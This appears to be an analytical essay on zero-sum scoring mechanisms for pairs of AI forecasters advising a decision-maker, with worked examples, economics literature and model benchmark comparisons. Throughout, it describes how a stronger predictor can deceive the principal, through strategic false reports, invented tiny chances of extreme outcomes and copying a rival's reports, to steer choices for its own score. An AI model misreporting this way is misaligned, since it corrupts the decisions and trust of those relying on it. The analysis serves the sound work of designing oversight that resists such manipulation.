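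The equal-beliefs theorem relies on this same ability to cancel out a rival's lie, but here the weaker predictor has to anticipate the right lie. If the stronger predictor expects this response, it can report 0 for A and 0.91 for B. The principal then takes B, and the stronger predictor earns about 0.08, far more than before, because its rival's defensive report of 0 for B was so inaccurate.

A safer defence for the weaker predictor is to report 1 for A and 0 for B. The stronger predictor can then at best tie the averages, and only by claiming that B is certain to succeed, which gains it nothing. The weaker predictor loses 0.01 with this defence if its rival is honest about A. It could avoid that loss by reporting 0.9 for A and its rival's belief, 0.5, for B, which would leave the rival nothing to exploit, but it would have to know that belief.

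The lies about A can't persist in equilibrium here. If each predictor reports its belief about B, each expects to win only 0.0001 when the principal takes B. A predictor would gain more than that by exposing a rival's lie about A, unless the lie is within 0.01 of the truth. With lies that small, A's average is at least 0.89, so the principal still takes A.

*Larger disagreements can lead the principal to choose the worse action.* In the first example, A's chance is 0.6, B's is 0.5, and the weaker predictor believes 0.1 about B. Suppose both predictors report 0.25 for A and their true beliefs about B. The averages are 0.25 for A and 0.3 for B, so the principal takes B. Each predictor expects to win 0.16 on B, because each is sure the other is wrong about it. Either could get A chosen by reporting its true chance, but would then win only $(0.6-0.25)^2 = 0.1225$. Neither has a reason to change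 its reports, so this is an equilibrium, even though both predictors are acting strategically and know that A is better.

The same reports form an equilibrium under optimistic-max. In both cases, the equilibrium holds only while the lie about A is smaller than the disagreement about B. A strategic weaker predictor can therefore prevent a tiny error from leading to a huge loss, but it can't prevent steering where the predictors disagree a lot.

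### Extremely good outcomes

The bound for optimistic-max relies on there being only two outcomes, because then a predictor can make an action look much better only by reporting a much higher chance of success. With more outcomes, it can instead report a tiny chance of an enormously valuable one.

Suppose success is worth 1, failure is worth 0, and a third outcome is worth 1,000. Neither action leads to the third outcome. Action A succeeds 60% of the time, and both predictors know it. Action B succeeds 50% of the time, and the weaker predictor says 49.9%. Under the quadratic score, the gap on B is $2 \times 0.001^2$, or two millionths.

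The stronger predictor moves a probability of 0.0002 from failure to the third outcome in its report on B. This raises B's apparent value by $0.0002 \times 1{,}000 = 0.2$ to 0.7, so an optimistic principal chooses B. The lie worsens the stronger predictor's score by $2 \times 0.0002^2 = 8 \times 10^{-8}$, which is 4% of the gap. The principal loses 0.1, a hundred times the weaker predictor's error. The stronger predictor could have made a worthless action look better than A by moving 0.0007 instead, while still worsening its score by less than two millionths.

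The bound has a general form, again worked from the definitions. Let $v$ be the list of outcome values, each measured from their average, and let $d_a$ be the straight-line distance between the weaker predictor's report on $a$ and the truth. Under the quadratic score, the principal's loss is at most

$$\lVert v \rVert\,(d_{a^*} + d_c),$$

where $\lVert v \rVert$ is the square root of the sum of the squared values. With outcomes worth 0 and 1, this reduces to the earlier bound. With the third outcome included, $\lVert v \rVert$ is about 816, and an error of a tenth of a percentage point allows a loss of up to 1.15, which is more than a certain success is worth.

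The log score penalizes this lie more heavily but doesn't prevent it. Shifting 0.0002 to an impossible outcome lowers the expected score by about 0.0002 under the log score, roughly 2,500 times as much as under the quadratic score. That loss exceeds the gap when the weaker predictor gives B 49.9%, but not when it gives B 48%, where the gap is about 0.0008. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains that the log score's harshest penalties are for understating the probability of rare outcomes, whereas the stronger predictor here is overstating one.

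The principal would also find it hard to catch the lie from experience. An outcome with a true probability of 0.0002 occurs about once in 5,000 decisions, so its absence from a few hundred is almost no evidence. More generally, Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, proved that proper scoring rules can fail to detect arbitrarily large differences in how forecasts treat extreme values. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) adds that evaluating forecasts of rare events can take large samples even when a suitable score exists.

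The 2023 post that introduced the mechanism describes extremely good outcomes as helpful. They do help when the predictors are equal, because they strengthen the threat that limits false reports about untaken actions. In the first example without the third outcome, a predictor can understate B by up to 0.1 without being punished, because its rival would have to exaggerate by at least that much to get B chosen. With the third outcome, the rival needs to add only slightly more than 0.0001 to that outcome's probability, so it can exploit almost any error about B.

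Against a weaker predictor, the same attack reliably benefits the stronger one. The stronger predictor loses almost nothing by making an action look good, so it can choose whichever action has the largest gap, with little regard for what the principal wants. Random-max no longer gives protection either. In the 0.9 and 0.5 example, the stronger predictor can tell the truth about A and add a 0.0005 chance of the third outcome to B. B then looks better than A whenever the principal follows the stronger predictor, and the principal loses 0.2 on average.

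Extremely bad outcomes have no such effect under optimistic-max, because the principal ignores the less favourable report. They make matters worse under mean-max, because the stronger predictor can claim that A is certain to end in catastrophe. This lowers the average so much that the principal might take an action far less than half as good.

The principal can remedy this by capping how much any outcome counts. If all values lie between 0 and 1 and there are $K$ outcomes, $\lVert v \rVert$ is at most $\sqrt{K}/2$, and small errors again allow only small losses under optimistic-max. But the cap will also make the principal pass up a real 0.0002 chance of something worth 1,000.

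### Why slight noise defeats the disagreement-seeking rule

The disagreement-seeking rule gives the strongest guarantee when the predictors are equal, but it requires their reports to match exactly. Hudson acknowledges that if the predictors make even slight errors, the principal takes a random action unrelated to its preferences. Suppose a hospital is considering a treatment, and one predictor puts the risk of death at 99.8% and the other at 99.9%. If they agree exactly about every other treatment, the rule requires the hospital to give this one. If they differ slightly about every treatment, the rule could still select it.

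A stronger predictor that can anticipate its rival's reports can do better than leave this to chance. It can copy those reports on every action except the one with the largest gap, and report truthfully on that one. The principal then takes that action because it is the only one on which the predictors differ, and the stronger predictor earns the whole gap. The copied errors don't lower its score because nobody scores them.

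The principal could ignore disagreements smaller than some tolerance, such as five percentage points. The stronger predictor would then only need to copy its rival approximately. It could also make a small disagreement large enough to count by exaggerating away from its rival's report. If the truth about B is 50% and the weaker predictor says 47%, the stronger one can say 52.1%, which is closer to the truth than 47% is but more than five points from the rival's report. In general, the stronger predictor can profit this way whenever its rival's error is larger than half the tolerance, however bad the action is for the principal.

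## When the weaker predictor knows it is weaker

So far, the weaker predictor has been wrong without suspecting it. But a predictor that is weaker only because it has less evidence may know that its rival has read a file it hasn't seen, and it can allow for that when deciding what to report.

Hudson spent much of the project looking for a combination of scoring rule and decision rule that would keep predictors honest when they have private information, and came to doubt that one exists. The main obstacle is that a predictor's report about an action is scored only if the principal takes that action. The predictor therefore gets a better expected score by reporting what it would believe about the action after learning that the principal had chosen it. The choice depends partly on the rival's report, so it reveals something about what the rival knows.

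In the example of the two mechanics, the new one thinks a repaired gearbox has a 50% chance of lasting a year. The owner will choose the repair only if her regular mechanic, who has looked after the car for years, is optimistic about it. So if she chooses it, her regular mechanic probably had a good reason for his optimism, and the chance is better than 50%. The new mechanic earns or loses money on his forecast only when she chooses the repair, so his most profitable forecast is above 50%, even though he believes the chance is 50%.

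### The winner's curse

Economists know this problem from auctions of things that are worth the same to every bidder, such as the minerals under a piece of land. Nobody knows the value beforehand, and the bidder who most overestimates it tends to win and lose money, which is called the winner's curse. A careful bidder therefore estimates what the land is worth if everyone else thought it was worth less. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2020* (2020) credits Robert Wilson with showing why the winner's curse leads rational bidders to bid less than their own best estimate.

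Winning an auction is bad news about the prize, but the owner's choice of a repair was good news about the repair. A predictor has to work out whether the principal's choice of an action is good or bad news about that action. This depends on how the principal decides and on whether the rival might have steered the principal to that action.

People often fail to make this adjustment. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) discusses an experiment by Avery and Kagel in which two bidders each saw one number between 1 and 4, and the prize was worth the sum of both numbers. The higher bidder won and paid the other's bid. In equilibrium, each bidder bids twice their own number. Inexperienced bidders instead bid roughly their own number plus 2.5, the average of the number they couldn't see, as if they could learn nothing about it from winning. Someone who saw a 1 should have bid 2, but this rule gives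 3.5.

Language models have made similar mistakes. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2025) simulated auctions with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, as the bidders. In the common-value auctions where winners paid their own bids, the bidders lost money on average in every setting. A predictor that knows its rival is better informed may therefore still respond incorrectly, although newer models may do better, and training on zero-sum payments might teach a predictor the adjustment through its losses.

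The closest match to unequal predictors is an auction with one informed bidder. Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Webber (1979), in *Competitive Bidding and Proprietary Information*, found that the less informed bidders earn nothing on average in equilibrium. Hendricks and Porter, in *An Empirical Study of an Auction with Asymmetric Information*, explain that they still bid because, if they all stayed away, the informed bidder would offer only the minimum price, and a less informed bidder could then profit by offering slightly more.

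In the simplest version of their model, the informed firm bids the average value of all the tracts it would rate below the one for sale. An uninformed firm that narrowly beats this bid learns that the tract belongs to that lower group, whose average value is about what it paid, so it breaks even. The uninformed firms also have to vary their bids unpredictably, because otherwise the informed firm would outbid them on every tract worth having and leave them the rest.

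Hendricks and Porter tested this on US offshore oil and gas leases sold between 1959 and 1969, next to tracts where companies had already found deposits. Companies that owned the neighbouring tracts knew more from their own drilling. At least one outsider bid in 69% of the auctions, and outsiders roughly broke even overall. They lost money on tracts where no neighbour bid and made money where one did. The winner's curse predicts this, since a neighbour's decision not to bid suggested that the tract was worth less.

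The outsiders' caution kept their average losses close to zero, and they could also have stayed out. A weaker predictor under zero-sum scoring, however, must report on every action, and it may lose on average no matter how cleverly it reports.

### A false report that leaves the decision right

In this example, the principal uses optimistic-max, breaks ties in favour of action A, and pays the predictors by the single-event Brier loss. Both predictors know that A succeeds with probability 0.6. The probability that B succeeds is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1, and only the stronger predictor knows which. The weaker predictor believes B succeeds with probability 0.5, but knows that its rival knows more. As before, the results come from the definitions rather than from a published source.

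Suppose the weaker predictor reports 0.5 for B. If B's chance is 0.9, the stronger predictor reports 0.9 and the principal takes B. If B's chance is 0.1, the stronger predictor would have to report more than 0.6 to get B chosen, and it would lose more than 0.25 by doing so and gain only 0.16. It therefore reports 0.1, and the principal takes A. The weaker predictor's report on B is scored only when B's chance is 0.9, so it loses $(0.5-0.9)^2 = 0.16$ half the time, or 0.08 on average.

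The weaker predictor should not report 0.9 just because the principal takes B only when its chance is 0.9. An optimistic principal would believe that report and take B every time. The choice of B would then no longer be evidence of its true chance, and the weaker predictor would lose 0.64 half the time.

| Weaker's report on B | Action if B's chance is 0.9 | Action if B's chance is 0.1 | Weaker's expected loss |
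|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (its belief) | B | A | 0.08 |
| 0.6 | B | A | 0.045 |
| 0.61 | B | B | 0.172 |
| 0.9 | B | B | 0.32 |

If the weaker predictor tells the truth about A, its best report on B is 0.6, the highest value that doesn't by itself make the principal choose B. This report is false, but the principal still takes the better action in both cases, because the choice between A and B now depends on the stronger predictor's report.

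The weaker predictor can do even better by also lying about A. If it raises its report on A, it can raise its report on B by the same amount without making the principal choose B. If it reports 0.75 for both, it is wrong by 0.15 whichever action the principal takes, and it loses 0.0225. The stronger predictor still gains nothing by lying, and the principal still takes the better action. So private information can lead a predictor to misstate even a probability it knows exactly.

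In this example the principal still makes the right decision, even though not every report is honest. That may be enough for a principal who only needs to choose between A and B, but it isn't enough for one who also wants to use the forecasts, for example to decide how much to spend preparing for a failure. The two predictors disagree about the action taken, and only one is right.

### How a false report can prevent steering

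Now suppose B's probability of success is either 0.5 or 0.1, again equally likely, and everything else stays the same. The weaker predictor gives B a 0.3 probability of success. A is the better action in both cases.

Suppose the weaker predictor reports 0.3 for B. If B's chance is actually 0.5, the stronger predictor can gain by claiming 0.61 to steer the decision. It loses 0.0121 for its own misreport but gains $(0.3-0.5)^2 = 0.04$ from the weaker predictor's error, a net gain of about 0.028. The principal's chance of success falls by ten percentage points. If B's chance is 0.1, the stronger predictor would lose 0.26 by making the same claim and still gain only 0.04, so it does not steer.

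The weaker predictor can work out that its rival will push B only when B's chance is 0.5, so its own report on B counts only in that case. If it reports 0.5, its rival can no longer beat it there. This report is further from the truth when B's chance is 0.1, but the stronger predictor would still lose 0.26 by steering in that case and gain only 0.16. The principal takes A in both cases, and the weaker predictor loses nothing.

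The weaker predictor doesn't have to get the calculation exactly right. Any report from 0.4 to 0.6 would prevent the steering, but reporting its honest belief of 0.3 would not.

A predictor that was sure B's chance was 0.3 would make the same first report as one that believed 0.3 because it knew it was missing evidence. Only the second would have a reason to change its report, since the first would expect to profit from its rival's exaggeration.

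This suggests that a predictor can allow for ignorance it knows about, but not for an error it hasn't noticed. The second part is fairly secure, because a predictor can't correct for something it has no reason to suspect. The first part rests on two small examples in which the weaker predictor knew both of B's possible chances, the odds of each, and how its rival would respond to any report. A real predictor might know only that its rival has better sources.

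Changing the odds in the first example can make honest reports lead to a bad decision. Suppose B's chance is 0.9 nine times out of ten and 0.1 the rest of the time, so the weaker predictor believes 0.82. If it tells the truth about A, it expects to lose 0.058 by honestly reporting 0.82 for B and 0.081 by reporting 0.6, so it reports 0.82. The principal then always takes B, even when the stronger predictor correctly warns that B's chance is only 0.1. Both predictors are honest, but an optimistic principal ignores bad news from the better-informed one. The weaker predictor could lose less and correct the decision by reporting just under 0.75 for both actions, but it would have to find this rather odd pair of false reports.

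The defence in the second example also depends on exaggeration being heavily penalised. The penalty is tiny if there is also an outcome worth a thousand times as much as success, as in the earlier example. A report of 0.5 then protects the weaker predictor only when B's chance is 0.5. When it is 0.1, steering brings a large gain. The weaker predictor knows that it is ignorant, but no single report on B is close to the truth in both cases.

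### What happens when advisers aren't paid for accuracy

Economists have studied similar problems in models of "cheap talk", where experts can say anything without penalty and care about what the decision-maker does. Predictors can likewise say anything about untaken actions without penalty, and the accuracy gap gives the stronger predictor a stake in the decision. But these models have no scoring rule, so their results apply only loosely here.

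When two experts both know the truth, a decision-maker can check one's report against the other's. *Cross-verification and Persuasive Cheap Talk* (2021) constructs an equilibrium in which the decision-maker responds to conflicting messages with a fixed action, and neither expert gains by deviating alone. This works because honest experts who know the truth never conflict. If they see the truth imperfectly, honest experts will sometimes disagree, so a disagreement no longer proves that anyone lied.

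Perfect knowledge doesn't guarantee good advice either. Krishna and Morgan found that consulting a second perfectly informed expert never helps if both are biased in the same direction, but always helps if their biases are opposed. Zero-sum scoring opposes the two predictors' interests, but that doesn't always make them favor different actions. The overconfident predictor in the earlier examples wanted the same action as its rival because it was mistaken about which of them would win.

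*Policy Advice with Imperfectly Informed Experts* (2011) found that the decision-maker can never obtain all of the experts' information when the experts are both noisy and biased. But the inefficiency shrinks towards zero in one equilibrium as the experts' information becomes more precise, and it also shrinks as the number of experts grows. Ambrus and Lu (2013), in *Almost Fully Revealing Cheap Talk with Imperfectly Informed Senders*, similarly found equilibria close to full revelation when the noise is small and the range of possible situations is large enough. Neither result is very reassuring about a pair in which one predictor is far less precise than the other. They also show only that good equilibria exist, not that the experts will reach one.

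A second adviser can even leave the decision-maker worse off. Karakoç (2022), in *Cheap Talk with Multiple Experts and Uncertain Biases*, considers two partly informed experts whose biases may be moderate or extreme. A decision-maker who worries enough about extreme bias may do better with only one of them. Park and Squintani (2024) study a leader choosing between an adviser with similar views but poor information and a more biased adviser with better information. A leader who has been consulting both may dismiss the like-minded adviser if the other becomes more biased. A principal who uses zero-sum scoring can't drop the weaker predictor, because the stronger one is scored against it.

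Comparing experts can also tempt the stronger one to mislead. *Garbling an evaluation to retain an advantage* (Andina-Díaz and García-Martínez, 2023) models two experts who each want to look more competent than the other. Honest reporting by both is an equilibrium if they start with equal reputations, but never if one has a much better reputation and the principal is unlikely to find out the truth. The stronger expert may then contradict its own evidence to disagree with its rival, because the principal will mostly blame the weaker expert for the disagreement.

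This temptation disappears when the truth comes out more often. Zero-sum payments depend on what happens after the chosen action, not on reputation. But a principal would create the same temptation by trusting one predictor more because the two disagreed about actions that weren't taken.

This doesn't happen in every unequal contest. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff*, by Horner and Onuchic, considers a judge choosing between an expert who knows the truth and a quack who knows nothing. They find an equilibrium in which the expert is honest, even though the judge favours more extreme claims. The judge in that model has some information of its own about the truth, which a principal might not have.

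### Pay for the margin, not for winning

Both predictors would be less honest if the principal simplified zero-sum scoring by giving a fixed prize to whichever scores higher, as most forecasting competitions do. This is true even when their forecasts don't affect anything.

*Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* showed that a forecaster who wants to beat a rival should typically exaggerate towards zero or one. This can make a forecaster with well-calibrated beliefs look overconfident. A decision-maker who knows about the exaggeration can correct for it, but will be overconfident if they take the reported probabilities literally.

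*Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar et al., 2025) analyzes a contest in which one forecaster knows more than the other. Suppose an event has a 30% chance. The stronger forecaster knows this, while the weaker one knows only that the chance is either 30% or 70%, with equal odds. With a single event and a single prize, the stronger forecaster reports 0% in equilibrium, and the weaker one picks 0% or 100% at random. The weaker forecaster wins 40% of the time this way, but would win only 30% of the time if it reported its belief of 50%.

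If forecasters are rewarded by the margin between their scores instead of for winning, the weaker one does better by reporting 50% than by guessing wildly. Against an honest rival, it would lose 0.04 on average by reporting 50%, and 0.29 by picking 0% or 100% at random. The random pick wins more often, but it loses by much more when it is wrong.

A prize for winning would also restore the forecasters' motive to steer the principal's choice of action. In the single-event contest, the stronger forecaster wins with probability $3/4 - p/2$, where $p$ is the chance of the less likely outcome. It wins almost 75% of the time if the outcome is nearly certain, but only 50% if the outcome is a toss-up. Unavoidable noise cancels under zero-sum scoring, but it still affects the chance of winning because luck helps the weaker forecaster. If the principal used these forecasts to choose an action, the stronger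 forecaster would prefer one with a predictable outcome, while the weaker would prefer one with an unpredictable outcome.

Monroe and colleagues show that a forecaster who is far ahead can do better by misreporting, even over many events. Moving its reports towards its rivals' reports lowers its average score but makes an upset less likely. Suppose there are at least 32 events, each with a true chance of 10% or 90%, and the other forecasters know nothing and report close to 50%. A leader that knows the true chances then does better by reporting 30% and 70% than by staying close to the truth. Monroe and colleagues also found that two forecasters will be roughly honest if each is unsure enough about the other's reports and neither expects to be far ahead. Unequal predictors are unlikely to meet the last condition, especially over a long series of events.

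Predictors can have reason to report dishonestly even when they are equal. Frongillo, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibria in Large Position-Optimization Games*, study contestants who all hold the same beliefs. When there are enough of them, in every equilibrium each contestant reports either 0% or 100% for each event. For a single event with a 70% chance, about 70% of the contestants would report 100% and the rest would report 0%. A principal could recover the real probability from a large crowd, but not from two predictors.

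*WOMAC* (Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem to combining a single prize with noisy outcomes. In its example, the experts' honest forecasts cluster around zero, while the outcome usually falls far to one side or the other. An honest expert wins only its even share of the time. An expert that reports a forecast just outside the cluster is closest to almost every outcome on that side, so it wins nearly half the time.

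A developer could create the same incentives without offering a prize. Suppose it scores two predictors by the margin in every round, then keeps the one with the higher total and discards the other. This rewards winning if the predictors aim to be kept, or if repeated selection favours those that come out ahead. The weaker predictor then does better by gambling and the stronger one by protecting its lead, although the scoring formula hasn't changed.

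## Choosing which AI predictors to pair

A principal who can choose the predictors can avoid much of this trouble by picking two that can't exploit each other's errors. The options, roughly from smallest expected gap to largest, are two copies of one model, two copies with random disturbances, two models trained together from the same starting point, and two models built separately by different developers.

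### Two copies of one model

If both predictors run the same network on the same evidence, neither can predictably beat the other on any action. In a comment on the 2023 post that introduced the mechanism, one researcher saw no principled reason why a single network shouldn't play both sides. Both sides have the same objective, so they have no need to specialise, and the game has an equilibrium in which they play the same strategy. Training then looks for a report $p^*$ that satisfies

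$$p^* = \arg\max_p \; \big[\, s(p_a,q_a) - s(p^*_a,q_a) \,\big],$$

where $a$ is the action the principal takes after seeing both $p$ and $p^*$.

This works only if training treats the second term as fixed. If both terms moved together, the difference would be zero for every report, and the network would learn nothing. A developer can prevent this by holding one copy's report constant while adjusting the other's. Hudson relies on the same condition for any pair of predictors.

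The condition is harder to guarantee once a model reasons about its own situation. Suppose a copy realises that its twin will reach the same conclusion it does. Both will then score zero whether they report honestly or lie to steer the principal, so any slight preference about what the principal does could determine what the copy reports. According to Hudson's post on the finished project, copies avoid this problem if they follow causal decision theory, which tells an agent to count only what its choice causes, not what the choice reveals about a twin. How to make a model follow that theory, and keep following it, is still an open problem.

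Copies don't always give identical answers, because language models generate text partly at random. *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) asked a model for each of 6,075 forecasts three times, and about 96% of the variance was between questions rather than between repeated answers to the same question. The remaining randomness gives a copy very little advantage. If the other copy's report typically differs from their shared belief by three percentage points, a copy that reports the belief exactly gains 0.0009 on average under the single-event Brier loss. Under optimistic-max, it can then exaggerate by at most three points before the expected loss from exaggerating exceeds that gain.

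### Why agreement between copies proves little

Suppose we pair two copies of a model that believes a treatment works 80% of the time, when it works 30% of the time. Both copies report 80%, the principal chooses the treatment, and both copies score zero because they are equally wrong. Hudson's argument still holds if we replace "the truth" with "what both predictors believe". The copies therefore have no motive to steer the principal, but the principal takes whichever action is best according to the model, even if the model is wrong.

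*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) separated shared error from random error in Fermi estimation, the rough estimation of quantities from general knowledge. One model's repeated answers to a question shared an error specific to that question. The errors left after subtracting it were almost uncorrelated, with correlations between −0.010 and +0.032. Averaging many copies of a model would therefore remove the random error but leave the shared error. The shared error also cancels out of zero-sum payments, so the payments can never reveal it.

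Letting copies of a model discuss their forecasts doesn't seem to help either. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) reports that discussion improved accuracy in groups of different models but not in groups of copies.

### Disturbing the copies at random

Another comment on the 2023 post proposed giving two instances of a model slightly different inputs. In the film example, if the model sees 1,000 of a user's ratings, the developer might change ten of them at random for each instance, such as from four stars to five. The developer could instead disturb the network's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. Either way, the two instances can disagree, but neither has a predictable advantage overall.

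Hudson replied that small disturbances might have discontinuous effects, and that predictors might distort their reports in anticipation. For example, suppose the model gives a user an 80% chance of liking a film because of high ratings for three related films, but its forecast drops to 40% if any of those three ratings changes. If ten ratings in a thousand are altered, there is about a 3% chance that the other instance's data has a change in one of the three. For an instance that has all three ratings and treats them as accurate, the expected gap on this film is $0.03 \times 0.4^2 = 0.0048$, so it can exaggerate by almost seven percentage points to get the film chosen without an expected net loss. For a film whose forecast depends a little on each of hundreds of ratings, the expected gap is close to zero.

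Both instances therefore have a reason to steer towards films whose forecasts depend on a few ratings. A developer can look for such cases in advance by running the model many times with different disturbances and recording how much its report on each action varies.

### Does training two models together close the gap?

The 2023 post suggested that two models which start out equal and train at the same time might stay roughly equal, with competition closing any small gaps. It also proposed ways to get a second model with fewer resources, such as sharing weights or using a saved snapshot of the first. An early snapshot is risky because the finished model has had more training and will probably predict better on at least some topics.

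In another reply, Hudson agreed that gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a network in small steps, pushes towards closing gaps. But nobody knew how small the gaps had to be, and the starting gap might be large.

The earlier example gives a rough test of this hope. A's chance of success is 0.6 and B's is 0.5, but the weaker predictor believes B's is 0.1. Under optimistic-max, the stronger predictor steers the principal to B, so the weaker one sees B's outcome. Suppose each outcome removes 1% of the weaker predictor's remaining error on average. The stronger predictor stops gaining from steering when that error falls to 0.1, because it has to exaggerate B's chance by that much to make B look better than A. This takes about 138 rounds, over which the principal loses about 14 successes.

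The principal then goes back to A, so nobody sees more outcomes from B, and the weaker predictor keeps believing that B succeeds 40% of the time. Competition has narrowed the gap only enough to make steering unprofitable. If A's chance of success later fell to 0.55, the stronger predictor would need to exaggerate by only 0.05, and steering would be profitable again. Under mean-max, where the lie about A carries no penalty, steering stays profitable however small the error on B becomes.

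Learning also depends on which predictor's reports determine the principal's choice. Under mean-max, a weaker predictor that has lost money on B might report 0 for B to avoid further losses. The principal then avoids B, so the weaker predictor never learns that B was better than it thought. Even many outcomes may not make up for a difference in capability. In the shipping example, a model that can't detect the pattern in customs inspections could observe hundreds of them and still give each cargo a 50% chance.

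Gradient descent creates another difficulty, which the comment on self-play also pointed out. The principal chooses among discrete actions, so a very small change in a report usually doesn't affect the choice. Gradient descent follows the effects of very small changes, so it would improve the forecast for the current action without teaching either model to get another action chosen. This makes steering harder to learn, but it also leaves errors about the other actions uncorrected. The developer can fix those errors by having the simulated principal occasionally take each action during training, which gives the weaker model outcomes to learn from even for actions that competition would have left untried.

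Hudson's separate reason for hope is that comparably capable models may end up with similar beliefs. It would then be hard to guess where one will beat the other, and guessing right would bring little reward, so the expected loss from manipulation may outweigh the gain. Hudson calls this a possible stopgap and doesn't expect it to hold for sufficiently powerful models.

The argument is weaker than it looks, even for ordinary models. To profit, a predictor only needs information about which actions its rival tends to predict less accurately, and a list of past scores by topic could provide that. It doesn't need information about whether the rival's estimate is too high or too low.

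### How much do leading models differ by topic?

The best current forecasters have similar average accuracy. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, tested eight recent models on 287 questions, letting them search only for material published before July 2026. On a scale where a constant forecast of 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100, the top five, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, scored 57 or 58, a difference of less than 0.01 in average squared error.

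Opus 5.5 was the most accurate without search, but it read less than one page per question and gained little from searching. Two open-weight models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, read the most and gained the most. The number of pages read was closely correlated with the gain from search (a rank correlation of 0.83). So part of the gap between two such forecasters is probably private information, and that part will be largest on actions where research helps most. On about a quarter of the questions, the agents did worse on average than an uninformed rival would have done by always predicting 50%.

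Two predictors with similar average errors can differ widely by topic. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested six models, without search, on settled questions from Polymarket, a prediction market. On the later questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 had average squared errors of 0.189 and 0.192. But Sonnet did much better on geopolitics (0.138 against 0.229), and Opus did better on weather (0.129 against 0.166).

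The geopolitics scores come from only 28 and 34 questions. Sonnet's training data ran until January 2026, after at least 480 of the later questions had resolved, so it may have included some of the answers. But versions of one model can differ too. On the same 34 geopolitics questions, the older Opus 4.1 had an error of 0.102, less than half the newer version's.

Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon (2026), in *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts*, found a similar pattern on open questions by comparing forecasts with market prices. Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had almost the same average squared distance from the market (0.0795 and 0.0791). Sonnet was further away on entertainment (0.0906 against 0.0680) and Gemini on finance (0.0957 against 0.0760). These figures measure disagreement rather than error, since a model that disagrees with the market may be right.

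Bhaskara and colleagues also found a way to predict where a model will do badly. They asked each model about past events and checked its answers. A model's squared error on a question was about 0.02 higher for each of the ten most similar past events that it misremembered. For each one it had no memory of, the increase was about a third as large. The data can't show that bad memory causes bad forecasts, but a principal could test both models on events related to the decision and look for gaps before any outcomes are known. Confident false memories are especially worrying in a weaker predictor, because they give it no reason to hedge.

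### Do different models make different mistakes?

A principal might accept a larger gap between predictors to get an independent second opinion, but models from different developers often make the same mistakes. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 questions and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77.

Part of that correlation is unavoidable. As *Regularized Ensemble Forecasting for Learning Weights from Historical and Current Forecasts* (2026) explains, even independent forecasters have correlated errors because they all face the same outcome. If a 30% event happens, everyone who said roughly 30% is wrong in the same direction. In Spiro's figures, the models' average squared error was about 0.175 and the human crowd's was 0.084, so, roughly, this unavoidable noise was probably at most half of the models'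 error. Noise alone would then produce a correlation of at most about 0.5, and the rest comes from shared mistakes.

Those models are old, but newer results don't suggest the problem is going away. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more correlated errors, as did models from the same developer. In Fermi estimation, where the right answer doesn't depend on chance, answers from different small models had a correlation of 0.59. At that correlation, thirty answers from different models are worth fewer than two independent ones.

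Brand is a poor guide to whether two models make different errors. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that a Gemma model and a Qwen model made more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) gave many models the same news and market data, and two Llama 4 models were among the pairs furthest apart. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) tested combinations of models on 113 questions. Mixing GPT-5 with Gemini 3 Pro improved on the better of the two by at most 0.6 points, on a scale where perfect foresight scores 100. Adding a model specially trained for forecasting gained about 2.7 points.

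The same disagreement that makes a second model useful also creates a motive to steer. If the principal averages two reports $p_1$ and $p_2$ and the outcome is $y$, the squared error of the average is

$$\tfrac12\big[(p_1-y)^2+(p_2-y)^2\big]-\tfrac14(p_1-p_2)^2.$$

The last term is the benefit of having two different opinions. But a predictor that trusts its own belief $p_1$ and sees its rival report $p_2$ expects to win $(p_1-p_2)^2$ if the principal takes that action. This is four times the benefit and is the same for both predictors, even if they are equally accurate. So the more a principal can learn from a pair's disagreement about an action, the stronger each confident predictor's incentive to get that action chosen.

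### Measuring the gap action by action

Two models can have the same average error and still differ in the way that matters. In the table, X and Y are two such models, and the principal wants success.

| Action | True chance | X's report | Y's report | X's squared error | Y's squared error | X's expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.0625 | +0.0625 |
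| C | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.0225 | 0 | −0.0225 |
| D | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.0400 | 0 | −0.0400 |
| Average | | | | 0.0156 | 0.0156 | 0 |

If both report honestly, an optimistic principal takes A. X can do better by claiming 0.71 for B, so that the principal takes B instead. X loses 0.0121 by exaggerating and gains 0.0625 from Y's error, so its expected score is 0.0504, and the principal's chance of success falls by ten percentage points. Y can't gain from X's errors this way. It would have to claim more than 0.70 for C or D, and either exaggeration would lose it more than it could gain. The models would look evenly matched on a benchmark that tried all four actions equally often.

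To find such a gap, the principal should compare the two models' scores on the same outcomes, separately for each action or type of action. Li and colleagues use this paired comparison for whole models, because it keeps hard questions from being mistaken for bad forecasting. If one model knows the true chance $q$ and the other is wrong by $d$, the average difference in their Brier losses is $d^2$, and its standard deviation on a single outcome is $2d\sqrt{q(1-q)}$. Detecting the gap at two standard errors therefore takes about

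$$n = \frac{16\,q(1-q)}{d^2}$$

outcomes. That is about 60 trials of B in the table. An error of 0.1 on an action with even odds would take 400, far more than the few dozen geopolitics questions in the Polymarket comparison.

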